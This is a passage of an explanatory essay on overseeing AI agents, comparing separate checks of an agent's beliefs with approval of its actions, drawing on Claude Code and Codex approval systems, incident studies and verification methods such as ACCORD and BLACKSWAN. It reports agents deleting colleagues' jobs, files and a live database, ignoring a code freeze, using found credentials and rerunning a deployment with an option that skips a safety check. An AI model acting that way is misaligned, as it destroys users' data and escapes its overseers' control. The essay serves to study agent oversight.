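# Checking what an AI agent believes before approving what it does: one checkpoint or two?

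## Two questions an overseer can ask about an agent

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model takes a goal in plain words, plans a series of steps, and carries them out through tools such as a command line, a web browser or a company's database. Because those steps change things outside the conversation, most products that run agents let an overseer, either a person or an automated checker, stop a step before it takes effect. A checkpoint is a point where the agent stops until the overseer gives a verdict.

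At most checkpoints, an overseer decides whether an agent may take an action, such as running a command, sending a message or deleting a file. But the agent chooses its actions based on what it believes about the situation, and a sensible choice can follow from a false belief. An overseer therefore has two questions to ask. The first is whether the agent's beliefs about the situation are true, and testing this is called a perception check. The second is whether the action should go ahead, and deciding this is called action authorization. A designer can have the overseer answer both questions at one checkpoint or at separate ones, and it is not obvious which catches more errors.

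### The cancelled job

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about the company's coding agent, gives an example adapted from Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour. A user said "cancel my job." A job is a computing task on a cluster, a pool of machines that many people share. The agent queried the cluster, picked the job with the closest name, and tried to delete it. Anthropic's reasons for blocking the deletion are that the user may have meant a different job and that the one the agent picked may have belonged to someone else.

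The published example leaves open whose job it was. If it belonged to a colleague, the agent made a false-belief error, which is an action that would be right if the agent's false belief were true. The user wanted a job cancelled, and deleting a job is how to cancel it, but the agent was wrong about which job to delete.

A wrong-action error is a bad or unauthorized choice based on accurate beliefs. Suppose instead that the agent correctly identifies the user's own job, then deletes the folder of results along with it, knowing that nobody asked for that. An overseer could verify every fact the agent relied on and find no errors, because the fault is in the agent's choice.

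A "belief" here means a claim that the action depends on, whether or not the agent ever put it into words, and the term implies no theory of machine minds. The agent in the example may never have produced the sentence "this job is the user's", but the delete command makes sense only if that sentence is true. Guesses are harder to classify. If the agent's working notes read "closest match, owner unknown", its information was accurate but incomplete, and the error was to delete something based on a guess. The command and the lost job are the same whether the agent held a false belief or acted on a guess, so sorting incidents into the two kinds requires some record of what the agent was relying on.

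Besides the state of the machines, the picture includes facts about the world, such as whose job this is and whether anyone is waiting for its output. It also includes facts about permission, such as what the user asked for and what they allowed. "Cancel my job" covers only one job, and it must be the user's. Another incident in Anthropic's log was entirely about permission. An agent deleted remote git branches, which are lines of work on a shared copy of the code, because it had misinterpreted an instruction. The agent could have had every technical detail about those branches right and still have been wrong about what the user wanted done with them.

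Permission facts, such as whether the user asked for the deletion, are easy to confuse with authorization. An overseer can look up what the user said in the transcript, but still has to decide whether to let the deletion run. The overseer may refuse it even if the user asked for it, or approve it even if the user did not ask.

Anthropic instead sorts dangerous actions by cause. Its honest mistakes, such as taking a shared resource for a test one, closely match false-belief errors. Its overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, consists mostly of wrong-action errors, such as using a credential that the agent happened to find. This second match is looser, because Anthropic counts the misread instruction about branches as overeagerness, while the definitions here make it a false belief about permission. The other two causes are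 prompt injection, in which hostile instructions are planted in something the agent reads, and a model that pursues a goal of its own. A planted instruction can cause either kind of error, by supplying a false fact or by appearing to be the user's wish.

### Two older models

The distinction between picture and action comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and long predates language-model agents. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the functions of an automated system into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. An aircraft system might gather and analyse data without human help but leave the choice of manoeuvre to the pilot.

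The cancelled job passes through all four stages. The agent acquires a list of jobs from the cluster, analyses the list to conclude that the job with the closest name is the user's, selects deletion, and sends the command. The false belief enters at the second stage. An approval prompt typically appears between the third and fourth, when the belief has already become a job number in a command. A separate perception check would come between the second and third.

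The other model describes what a good picture of a situation requires. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley defined situation awareness in 1995, and IEEE's *Situational Awareness* sets out her three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will probably do next. Endsley had human operators in mind, but the levels can also be applied to the agent. Perception is reading the list of jobs correctly, comprehension is knowing which entry belongs to the user, and projection is foreseeing what will be lost if that entry disappears. The agent in the example may have read the list perfectly, but it failed at comprehension, so a "perception check" has to cover more than perception.

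Projection involves both questions. Somebody can check before the deletion whether the job has saved any intermediate results, but judging whether losing two days of computing is acceptable is part of authorization. Parasuraman and colleagues wrote about which functions to automate and how far, and Endsley wrote about what an operator needs to know. Their models suggest where to divide the checking, but they don't settle how to arrange it or provide evidence that dividing it there helps.

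### Four arrangements

Applied to the cancelled job, the possible designs come down to four.

| Arrangement | What the overseer receives | What happens to the colleague's job |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Nothing | The agent deletes it |
| Action check only | The delete command, with the job's number | It survives if the overseer thinks to ask whose it is |
| Both questions on one screen | The command, the job's owner and the user's own words, with a single verdict to give | It survives if the overseer notices the owner's name before approving |
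| Two checkpoints | First the claim "this is the user's job", with the owner's name; the command only if the claim passes | It survives if the first check turns up the mismatch |

The third row gives the overseer more information than the second, and the fourth separates the verdicts without adding information. A study that compares an action check with two checkpoints changes both the information and whether the verdicts are separate, so if two checkpoints do better, the improvement may come entirely from showing the overseer the owner's name. Measuring the effect of separation alone requires comparing the third row with the fourth.

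Adding a second checkpoint is also different from adding a second overseer. One engineer can handle both checkpoints by confirming who owns the job and then approving the deletion. A two-person rule, which requires a second person to agree before something dangerous happens, adds an overseer but may not add a checkpoint. For example, two engineers can both approve a delete command because it matches what the user asked for, without either of them checking who owns the job. The first checkpoint may not need a person at all, because a read-only probe, meaning a query that reports the state of a system without changing it, can return the job's owner.

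One reason to use two checkpoints is that the two questions need different evidence. An overseer can settle ownership by checking the cluster's records, but deciding whether a deletion is worth the risk takes judgment about its consequences. With a single "approve" button, the overseer can judge the risk without noticing the question of ownership, particularly when the command looks like a natural response to the request. A separate checkpoint for what the agent believes forces someone to state the belief and test it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh argue that people who supervise agents must assess the agent's assumptions and intermediate steps as well as its outputs. They also warn that an approval prompt becomes nominal when the user lacks the knowledge and visibility to act on it. This supports checking the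 agent's beliefs but doesn't show whether that check needs its own checkpoint.

One argument against two checkpoints is that every stop uses up attention, and people who approve many prompts come to approve them without looking. A first verdict of "facts confirmed" may also make the second reviewer less careful, and the facts can change between the two reviews. A more basic objection is that an agent relies on many beliefs, and the proposed action shows which of them matter. Nobody needs to know who owns job abc123 until the agent proposes to delete it. A perception check that runs before any action is proposed may test the wrong facts, and one that runs while the reviewer can see the action is already close to the single screen.

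Splitting one checkpoint into two is worthwhile if it raises the catch rate without adding too many false stops or too much delay. The catch rate is the share of real errors that a checkpoint stops. A false stop occurs when a checkpoint blocks a sound action or a true belief.

### How agent platforms ask for approval in 2026

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are the two coding agents whose makers describe their approval systems in most detail, and both systems are built around approving actions. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and the user approves or refuses each one. Since August 2026 Anthropic has been replacing this with auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic now lists auto mode as the default for interactive terminal sessions. Auto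 mode allows read-only actions and most edits in the working directory without review, applies the user's own rules to some other cases, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. When Claude Code sends the request itself, it removes the output of those commands, because a hostile file or web page could otherwise manipulate the verdict. Anthropic acknowledges that, as a result, if the user never named "job abc123", the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found that number in a query or made it up. The classifier therefore cannot directly check who owns the job. Its default rules instead address whether the agent has permission to delete it. They block the deletion of a stored resource that the agent did not create in the session and the user did not name, and they let the agent delete the exact jobs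 it started itself. Such a rule protects the colleague's job without establishing who owns it, but it produces a false stop if the job was the user's after all.

Some facts do reach the classifier. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code runs a status query and gives the classifier the result, which shows whether there is any work to lose. This is a small example of the third arrangement, in which a read-only probe informs an action check. A separate filter scans what the agent reads and attaches a warning to anything that resembles a planted instruction. This filter tests for hostility rather than truth, so it isn't a first checkpoint on the agent's beliefs. An honest list of jobs with confusingly similar names would pass.

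Codex runs inside a sandbox that limits its access to files and the network. Under its usual policy, it asks for approval only when it needs to go beyond those limits. The user approves requests by default, but a reviewer agent can do so instead. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the exact request and a compact transcript that includes relevant tool outputs. It could therefore see the cluster's response, including the owner's name if the query returned one. It can also run read-only checks to fill gaps, though it "does so rarely".

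*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and went unreviewed. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Only three of the denials ended with the agent stopping to ask a person.

The closest thing to a separate first checkpoint is Claude Code's plan mode. The agent reads files, explores, and writes a plan, and in most sessions it cannot edit the source until the user approves. The user can then hand the work to auto mode, review each edit by hand, or send the agent back to plan some more. Users seem to treat plans differently from individual permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rejection rate at 39% for plans and 3% for prompts. This is weak evidence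 for splitting the two questions, because plans are bigger and rarer than commands, and users may reject a plan because they want a different design, even when the agent's beliefs are correct. A plan also mixes what the agent believes with what it proposes to do, and a user could approve one that includes "delete job abc123" without knowing whose job that was.

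## How a false belief gets through a review of the action

An agent with a false belief may choose an action that would make sense if the belief were true, and ask for approval without stating the belief. An overseer who cannot see the mistake, or who shares it, may then approve the action.

Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, destroyed 110 legal documents stored in iCloud, Apple's storage service. iCloud can keep a file online and leave an empty placeholder on the user's computer. The agent copied a set of these placeholders, treated the copies as the real files, and deleted the originals. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) lists the incident among 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. Deleting the originals after a successful copy is an ordinary way to move files, so an overseer who saw only the delete command would have had little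 reason to refuse it.

Comparing the copies with the originals might not have helped either, because a copied placeholder has the right checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents) and so passes the user's own test. The useful check was whether the files on the computer contained any data. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt the incident offline and ran agents on it. OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 each lost the files in three runs out of three, and neither lost any in a matched version without the hazard. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, did not make the mistake.

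### From the mistake to the approval

Agents can misread a fact, assume it or forget it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, describe an agent that had to build a website inside a project's folder. Its command to enter the folder failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It built the whole site in the wrong place, and the first error message appeared 21 steps later. Forgetting tends to happen in long sessions, when the software condenses earlier messages to save space. Wang, Alam and colleagues describe how an assistant called OpenClaw lost an instruction this way. Its user had told it only to suggest deletions, but it deleted more than 200 emails.

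Zhao and colleagues observe that once the agent adopts a false premise, its later reasoning stays consistent with that premise. An overseer who checks whether the command follows from the plan will find that it does.

The request for approval usually leaves the premise out, and often the agent never wrote it down. Wang, Alam and colleagues had a language model read 164 sessions in which an agent had caused harm. In 64 of them, the agent had already read output that showed the hazard, such as a list of files with a size of zero. The agent never named the hazard in its own text before acting, although in 15 of the 64 sessions it quoted the evidence without treating it as a risk. An overseer would therefore have had few chances to notice the problem in the agent's notes, and more in the raw output.

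Even blocking the action may leave the false belief in place. *StateWise* (2026), which proposes a way to repair the stored facts that agents rely on, gives the example of an agent whose memory wrongly lists a git branch as unprotected. The agent prepares to overwrite the branch's history. If an overseer blocks only that command, the false entry stays in memory and can affect the agent's next plan.

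### What the request shows

Zhong and colleagues count user review as a contributing cause in 105 of their 290 reports. In 80 of these the approval was automatic, so there was no overseer to mislead. In 31, including a few of those 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the user is approving whatever the script contains. One Codex prompt displayed only the first of several chained commands.

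Showing the effect of a command would expose some false beliefs but miss others. In one report, Claude Code lost track of which folder it was in after the user interrupted it, and a command meant to empty a build folder ran in the project's main folder instead. A list of the files about to be deleted would have revealed the error. In the iCloud case, such a list would have looked correct, because the agent did intend to delete those files but was wrong about the copies. Zhong and colleagues found a similar limit with a filesystem they built to show an agent the effects of each command and let it undo them. Agents noticed and reversed hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks, but in the other 3 the damage looked to them like part of the task.

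The classification has no category for an agent's mistaken view of the files, so it is unknown how many of the 290 reports began with one. Zhong and colleagues attribute 130 reports to a wrong action by the model, which they divide into pursuing the wrong goal (76), exceeding the requested scope (50) and using a tool incorrectly (27), with some overlap. A false belief could have led to any of these. The collection also includes 83 reports of weaknesses that had caused no demonstrated harm, so its percentages are not accident rates.

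Such errors fall under honest mistakes, one of the four causes of dangerous actions that Anthropic lists. Anthropic tuned the auto mode classifier to catch both honest mistakes and overeager actions, but its article gives no separate catch rate for honest mistakes. The test on real incidents used 52 overeager actions, and the classifier let 17% of them through.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had permitted the action. It took a request such as "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as consent to overwrite the branch's history. The classifier itself held a false belief, whether or not the agent shared it, and a better description of the command would not have corrected it.

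### Hawaii, Revlon and Replit

On 13 January 2018 an officer at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent the whole state a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. According to preliminary findings by the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), presented in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018), a supervisor had begun an unannounced drill by playing a recorded message over the phone to the officers on duty. The recording opened and closed with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also contained the sentence "this is not a drill". The officer at the terminal reported hearing that sentence and missing the rest. They chose a live alert from a menu and clicked yes when prompted to confirm that they wanted to send it.

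Yes is the right answer for someone who believes that a missile is coming. The prompt tested whether the officer intended to send the alert, which they did. It was a poor check even of the action, since it used the same words for tests and live alerts and did not display the message again. Better wording could have shown the officer that the alert was live, but not that there was no missile. Others in the same room could have corrected the officer because they had heard the word "exercise", and so could US Pacific Command, the supposed source of the call, which knew that nobody had launched anything. The agency did not require the officer to consult anyone, and it took 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert systems.

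The officer refused to speak to the FCC, so Wiley left open the possibility that they knew it was a drill and selected the live alert by accident. A prompt marked "live" might well have caught that mistake. The FCC's final report favoured the explanation that the officer mistook the drill for a real attack. The Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error* quotes a passage from it saying that the officer "believed that the missile threat was real".

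Citibank's mistaken payment to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company, got through more reviewers. In August 2020 the bank meant to pass on $7.8 million in interest but instead wired nearly $1 billion of its own money, the entire balance of the loan, according to the law firm Herrick's account of the litigation, *Revlon Lenders Must Return $500 Million Mistaken Wire Transfer to Citibank N.A*. *When Six Eyes Just Aren't Enough*, an article by another law firm, Cadwalader, explains how it happened. The easiest way to make the payment was to enter it in the bank's software as a full repayment of the loan, with the interest going to the lenders and the principal to an internal account. But the software sent every payment outside the bank unless someone overrode that default. The transfer went through the bank's "six-eye" procedure, which required three people to approve it, and the principal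 still went out.

The instruction made sense only if the software would keep the principal inside the bank. Nobody at Citibank wanted to give the money away, so the approvers either believed that it would stay or approved without considering the setting. The outcome alone does not show whether they shared a false belief or were inattentive, so this case is weaker evidence than the Hawaii one. Either way, none of the three approvals tested whether the software would keep the principal inside the bank.

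The best-known case with a coding agent is harder to classify. In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a platform for building software, deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), it did so despite repeated instructions not to make changes. An agent that knows about a freeze and changes the database anyway has made a wrong-action error, whatever else it believed. Wang, Alam and colleagues tested a further cause suggested by the public reports, that the agent's development work used the same database as the live site.

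In the reconstruction, a user asks the agent to fix a broken search function. The project's documentation states that testing and production use the same database, and the test suite rebuilds one of that database's tables. An agent that runs "make test" to check its repair therefore wipes 1,206 production records. The models did this in about half of the sessions. In 15 control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database, no records were lost.

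"Make test" is a routine programming command that mentions neither a database nor a deletion, so an overseer could approve it in good faith. Wang, Alam and colleagues didn't have Replit's logs, so their experiment shows that models can go wrong this way but doesn't establish what the original agent believed. When they ran the same case in Codex and Claude Code, the agents usually noticed the freeze and asked for permission, so the safety of the records depended on whoever reviewed the request.

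The same researchers tested whether supplying the missing fact would change the agent's behaviour. They used the cases that each model had repeated most often, in which harm occurred in 85% to 98% of sessions, and added a note after each tool output. When the note stated the hazard and its consequence, such as that the tests delete the production database, harm fell to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the other four models. When the note left out the consequence, harm stayed between 58% and 82%. An irrelevant note of the same length made almost no difference. This is good evidence that missing information caused much of the harm, but the researchers gave the information to the agent and did not test a separate checkpoint.

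### How often errors begin with a belief

The most direct count comes from Zhao and colleagues, who studied 1,184 failed runs by seven models on a benchmark of command-line tasks. A language model drafted the labels, and two people independently reviewed each run to decide which error determined the outcome and what caused that error. The most common cause, at 30.7%, was a false premise, meaning an unverified assumption about the task or the environment. Adding misread output and ignored contrary evidence brings the total to 39.2%. Their broader "epistemic" category reaches 57.9%, but it also includes neglected requirements and acting before checking, and some of those cases are wrong-action errors.

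In the median failed run, the decisive error came at step 7 of 27, and the first visible sign of trouble came around step 16. Zhao and colleagues also had a separate model read 600 runs in progress, without testing the agent's assumptions, and judge whether each had already failed beyond recovery. It caught only 15% of the failures caused by false premises when given just the task's name, and 32% when also given the requirements.

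The results differ in records of real use. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to a coding agent. The most common problem was that the agent had broken an explicit constraint. The table sorts the main categories from three studies using the definitions of false-belief and wrong-action errors given above, not the studies' own definitions.

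| Study | What it counted | Closest to a false belief | Closest to a wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 1,184 failed benchmark runs | False premise 30.7%, misread output 4.4%, ignored contrary evidence 4.1% | Neglected requirement 14.9% |
| Tang and colleagues | 16,118 episodes of developer pushback, with overlapping labels | Misread the developer's intent 27.0%, misread the project 11.6% | Broke an explicit constraint 38.3%, exceeded the scope 10.2% |
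| Wang, Alam and colleagues | 72 public incidents with real-world harm | Wrong target 23 incidents | Overreached the goal 10, disregarded an instruction 7 |

Some of this sorting is arguable, because the labels rarely distinguish an agent that forgot a constraint, and so had a false belief about what it may do, from one that remembered the constraint and broke it. Another 21 of the 72 public incidents fall under "unchecked authority", where an agent took a high-impact step that a human process would have restricted. These could be either kind of error.

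Each count has limitations. The benchmark doesn't include colleagues whose jobs an agent could delete, and its models date from 2025. Tang and colleagues can detect a false belief only if the developer noticed the result and complained. Their labels for causes are also unreliable: two human annotators agreed on 65% of a sample, and the language model that labelled the full set matched the agreed answers 72% of the time. Public incidents over-represent failures that people find worth reporting. None of the three studies counts errors that a human reviewer looked at and approved, so we can't tell from them how often false beliefs get through an action check.

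Agents can also be wrong about whether they have succeeded. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, examined 1,074 benchmark runs that an agent had declared finished. In 393 of them, the environment still held a wrong value that the agent had entered and the system had confirmed as stored. The confirmation showed only that the system had saved the value, so an overseer who took it as proof that the value was right would share the agent's mistake.

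In a second benchmark, every write that the system reported as successful had happened, so the researchers created a mismatch by undoing a write. They then gave the next model a history that showed the write as either successful or failed. The false report of success lowered the share of completed tasks from 45% to 28%.

New evidence does not always correct a false belief. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied agents in a text-based simulated household that ignored what they had just observed. An agent might see a knife on a table and then go looking for a knife. To measure belief, the researchers asked the model yes-or-no questions and compared how strongly it favoured each answer, after subtracting the leaning it showed when asked without any history. Before acting, the agents leaned neither way. After acting, but before seeing the result, they leaned strongly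 towards a wrong answer, and seeing the result moved them only slightly. Adding a true description of the situation corrected the belief and raised the success rate. The agents were specially trained for these tasks, and the researchers selected 100 cases in which an agent had already ignored an observation, so the experiment explains how a belief can survive contrary evidence but not how often this happens in commercial agents.

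### When the belief is true

A perception check would not catch a bad action by an agent that has its facts right. In another case from Anthropic's log, a deployment failed an automatic check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. The agent chose to bypass a safeguard, and nothing in the example suggests that it was wrong about what had failed or what the option did.

Wang, Alam and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of error experimentally. They rewound 208 harmful sessions to the first harmful step and let the same model choose again, changing one thing at a time. In 53 sessions, a warning about the hazard at least halved the harm wherever they placed it, so they concluded that the agent had never seen the hazard. In 42 others, the agent kept taking the harmful step whatever they changed, even when they warned it immediately beforehand. DeepSeek-V4-Flash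 and Gemini 3.5 Flash accounted for 37 of those 42, and GPT-5.6-luna for none, so the balance between the two kinds of error depends heavily on the model. Some of the 42 may still involve false beliefs, because an agent can read a warning and carry on as if it were untrue, much as the household agents did.

An action check can stop harm in such cases if the overseer sticks to what the user asked for. Wang, Alam and colleagues added a simulated user who approved only actions that the task called for, and none of the resulting 135 sessions ended in harm. Unlike most human reviewers, this simulated user never tired of prompts and always knew the task. The strict rule also lowered the agent's completion rate with GPT-5.6-luna, from 94 of 234 sessions without any defence to 7 of 27.

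## How a perception check works

To stop an error that begins with a false belief, an overseer has to test the belief. That takes five steps: list the claims that the proposed action depends on, find evidence that doesn't come from the agent's own account, test each claim against that evidence, mark it true, false or unknown, and decide what happens if the answer is unknown. For the cancelled job, the overseer would list "this job belongs to the user", query the cluster for the job's owner, and compare the two names. This case is easy because the decision depends on a single claim, which one query can check.

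### Listing the facts

The list starts from the proposed action. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a shopping agent to order the items on an emailed checklist. The cart already holds three unrelated items from earlier browsing. An agent that orders the whole cart assumes it contains only items on the checklist. This assumption can be identified from the order command but not from the user's request.

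ACCORD is a checking system that starts from the proposed action. It lets the agent read data freely but pauses every write (an action that changes something, such as placing an order or deleting an email). A second model, the grounding agent, receives the proposed write, the task and the transcript so far. It checks whether the command is one the software accepts, whether each person or item is the right one, and whether the write meets the task's conditions. Then it approves or rejects the write.

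Jiang and colleagues also tested what happens when an agent surveys its surroundings before proposing anything, which bears on whether a perception check can come first. They used AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent runs errands for a fictional user across nine simulated apps. On the 168 standard tasks, GPT-5-mini completed 63.7% without help and 61.9%, or three fewer tasks, when told to explore first. It completed 69.6% when told to inspect actual content instead of assuming it, 72.0% with both instructions, and 78.0% with both instructions and the grounding agent.

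The early survey did not help on its own, which is consistent with the concern that a check made before any action exists will test the wrong facts. But the agent did the survey itself, and no overseer judged the result. On AppWorld's harder "challenge" split, the two instructions raised completion from 42.0% to 60.4% and the grounding agent added only 2.2 points, so most of the gain came from telling the agent to look, which needs no checkpoint.

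A list drawn from the proposed action can't cover an action the agent never proposes. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to delete a payment card from every app, and the agent deletes it from one and assumes that no other app stores it. Every fact behind that deletion may be true. The agent's assumption can be checked when it declares the task finished, so ACCORD treats that declaration as a write and checks it too.

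### Evidence from outside the agent's account

An agent may miss a fact because it never looked for it or because it saw the fact and ignored it. Jiang and colleagues sorted 30 failed AppWorld runs and found that the agent had never fetched the necessary information in 11 and had overlooked it in 10. In 30 failed runs in a simulated household, the numbers were 8 and 20. The samples are small, and a language model labelled the AppWorld runs, but both problems are common. An overseer can find an overlooked fact by rereading the transcript, but needs a read-only probe to find one that the agent never fetched.

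A transcript contains both the agent's remarks and the output of its tools, but only the tool output is evidence from outside the agent. That output may be out of date, and it may contain planted instructions, which need separate screening.

Review without outside evidence can do more harm than good. Jiang and colleagues had the model criticise and revise each proposed write by reasoning alone. Completion fell from 63.7% to 60.1% on the standard AppWorld tasks, from 42.0% to 40.1% on the challenge split, and from 70.6% to 62.4% on the household tasks. In the transcripts, the model often made a wrong assumption about its surroundings and then confidently rejected an action because of it. A check that works this way will produce false stops. For the same reason, when ACCORD's grounding agent rejects a write, the system is designed to return the evidence the agent observed, without the agent's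 opinion.

Fresh evidence doesn't make the grounding agent independent, because it sees the proposed write and the agent's reading of the task before it decides anything. Its check is therefore primed, meaning it is made after seeing the answer to be confirmed. If the agent has misread what the user wants, the grounding agent may adopt the same misreading and gather accurate evidence about the wrong question.

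### Looking for support or for a refutation

A checker can look for evidence that an action is right or for evidence that it is wrong. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) argues for the second approach, because a wrong action can pass every test of whether it is right. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the attendees.

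Suppose a dinner bill was $120 and the invitation names four people, including the user. The agent proposes to request $30 from each of the other three. A checker looking for supporting evidence confirms that the bill was $120 and that those three names are on the invitation, so the requests go out. But one guest had cancelled by message. Only three people ate, so each owes $40, and the agent has requested $30 from someone who wasn't there.

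A checker looking for a refutation starts by asking how the requests could be wrong. Somebody on the invitation could have stayed at home, so the checker looks at the user's messages. Looking for support and looking for a refutation logically test the same thing, since "all four came" is false exactly when "somebody stayed at home" is true. A careful checker looking for support could also have listed attendance as a condition. In practice, though, the two approaches bring different questions to mind, so the checker looks in different places.

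Oh and colleagues turned this into a procedure called BLACKSWAN, which runs before every write and has three steps:

- **Expect.** The agent predicts what the write will accomplish, such as "everyone who attended receives a request for an equal share".
- **Suspect.** It lists up to five specific ways in which that prediction could be false and ties each to a part of the command, such as the variable that holds the guest list. The prompt suggests what to look for: the wrong object, an incomplete set, a wrong value, something already in the environment that changes the result, or words in the task that the command ignores.
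- **Test.** It tries to settle each suspicion from the transcript or with read-only probes. One confirmed suspicion blocks the write, and the agent drafts a new one using what it found.

The agent must list all its suspicions before it gathers new evidence. Oh and colleagues argue that a model that raises and checks doubts in a single loop tends to raise only the ones it expects to resolve easily, and that what it finds then shapes what it doubts. They compare the fixed list to preregistration, in which scientists commit to a hypothesis before they collect data. The agent must also give a verdict on every suspicion on the list, so it can't quietly drop an awkward one.

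They tested the two ideas separately on the challenge split, using the model Qwen3.5-27B with its thinking mode (extended reasoning before each answer) off. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

| What the checker asks | List fixed before testing | No fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| How could this action be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What must be true for this action to be right? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

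Looking for a refutation added 5.6 points with a fixed list of doubts and 0.1 without one. The list added 8.9 points when combined with the search for a refutation and 3.4 without it. If people behave similarly, telling a reviewer to be sceptical will achieve little unless the reviewer first writes down what to doubt. The experiment supports listing doubts and testing them in separate stages, but both stages belong to the perception check. It doesn't compare one checkpoint with two.

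### When the answer is unknown

BLACKSWAN and ACCORD both let an action through when a relevant fact remains unknown. BLACKSWAN marks a suspicion "deferred" when probing can neither confirm nor dismiss it, typically because the answer depends on running the write, as with a network failure during the call. Deferred suspicions don't block the write. ACCORD has only two verdicts, and it instructs its grounding agent to approve by default and to reject only when an observation confirms a violation.

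Both systems also limit how many times they block the agent. After a set number of rejections, ACCORD executes the agent's writes regardless. BLACKSWAN allows three redrafts at each step and then runs the last draft, even if the agent has just confirmed a suspicion about it.

These rules make sense on a benchmark, where a stalled agent fails the task just as a wrong one does, but they would be reckless for the cancelled job. If the cluster returns no owner, even a 5% chance of destroying two days of a colleague's computing is an expected loss of more than two hours, while asking the user takes a few minutes. An overseer can reasonably let an unknown pass when the action is easy to undo, but otherwise the safer default is to stop and find out more.

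How the checker reports an unknown also matters. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that is about to change lanes but hasn't checked its blind spot. Software that simulates possible futures may happen to produce only those in which the lane is clear. A record that lists the blind spot as uncertain gives the car a reason to check it first.

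In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, agents could ask a separate tracker where an object might be in a simulated household or a simple science laboratory. One version of the tracker answered only that the agent had not yet seen the object, while the other listed the places where it could still be. Two of the smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, did consistently better with the list. For the cancelled job, "the owner is either the user or one of two colleagues" would likewise be more useful than "owner unknown". The researchers built the trackers by hand from the simulations' rules, so the lists were accurate, but a real checker's lists might not be. The agents used the trackers' answers to plan, and no overseer took part.

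An unknown can also come from the request itself. When an instruction has several plausible meanings, BLACKSWAN may raise the same suspicion about one draft after another without resolving it. Oh and colleagues suggest treating this repetition as a sign that the agent should ask the user.

### What the AppWorld scores measure

With thinking on, Qwen3.5-27B completed 84.7% of the 417 challenge tasks using BLACKSWAN, 63.5% using ACCORD and 58.4% with no verification. Oh and colleagues rebuilt ACCORD from its published description because its code wasn't available. They gave every method one worked example in the prompt. With three examples, the rebuilt ACCORD reached 71.9%, slightly more than the 69.8% that Jiang and colleagues report for the same model. BLACKSWAN leads that stronger version by about 13 points instead of 21.

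ACCORD's benefit also depended on the model. On the challenge split, the rebuilt version scored slightly below no verification with GLM-5.3-Flash (76.7% against 77.5%) and with the small Qwen3-4B (8.6% against 12.2%). BLACKSWAN improved every model tested. One reason may be that ACCORD's checker more often read nothing from the app where the fault lay. This happened in 53.1% of ACCORD's failures, compared with 11.3% of BLACKSWAN's.

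These scores measure task success, the share of tasks whose results passed every test, not catch rates. In BLACKSWAN the agent checks itself, and in the rebuilt ACCORD the checker was the same model as the agent. Neither involved a human overseer.

The closest measure to a catch rate is how often BLACKSWAN and ACCORD blocked the action that ends a task. BLACKSWAN blocked it in 20.7% of failed tasks and 2.9% of successful ones. ACCORD blocked it in 1.8% of failed tasks and 4.1% of successful ones, so a block by ACCORD at that point did not suggest that the task had gone wrong. These figures are only a rough guide, because a block can lead the agent to fix its mistake and complete a task it would otherwise have failed.

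BLACKSWAN blocked 54.4% of all the actions it examined, compared with 8.4% for ACCORD. That rate is tolerable when software handles the block and the agent drafts again, although on three of the four models BLACKSWAN cost between 1.5 and 9.4 times as much as running without checks. If a person had to resolve the blocks, about every second write would need their attention, leaving them little time for other work.

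Both systems look up the facts with the proposed write in view, then make a single decision about it, so they resemble asking both questions on one screen. Their gains are evidence for checking what an agent believes, but don't establish whether that check should have its own checkpoint.

### The school bus in Austin

People can also do the checking, and their answers can be wrong. Waymo's driverless taxis can send questions to remote workers. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes one such question.

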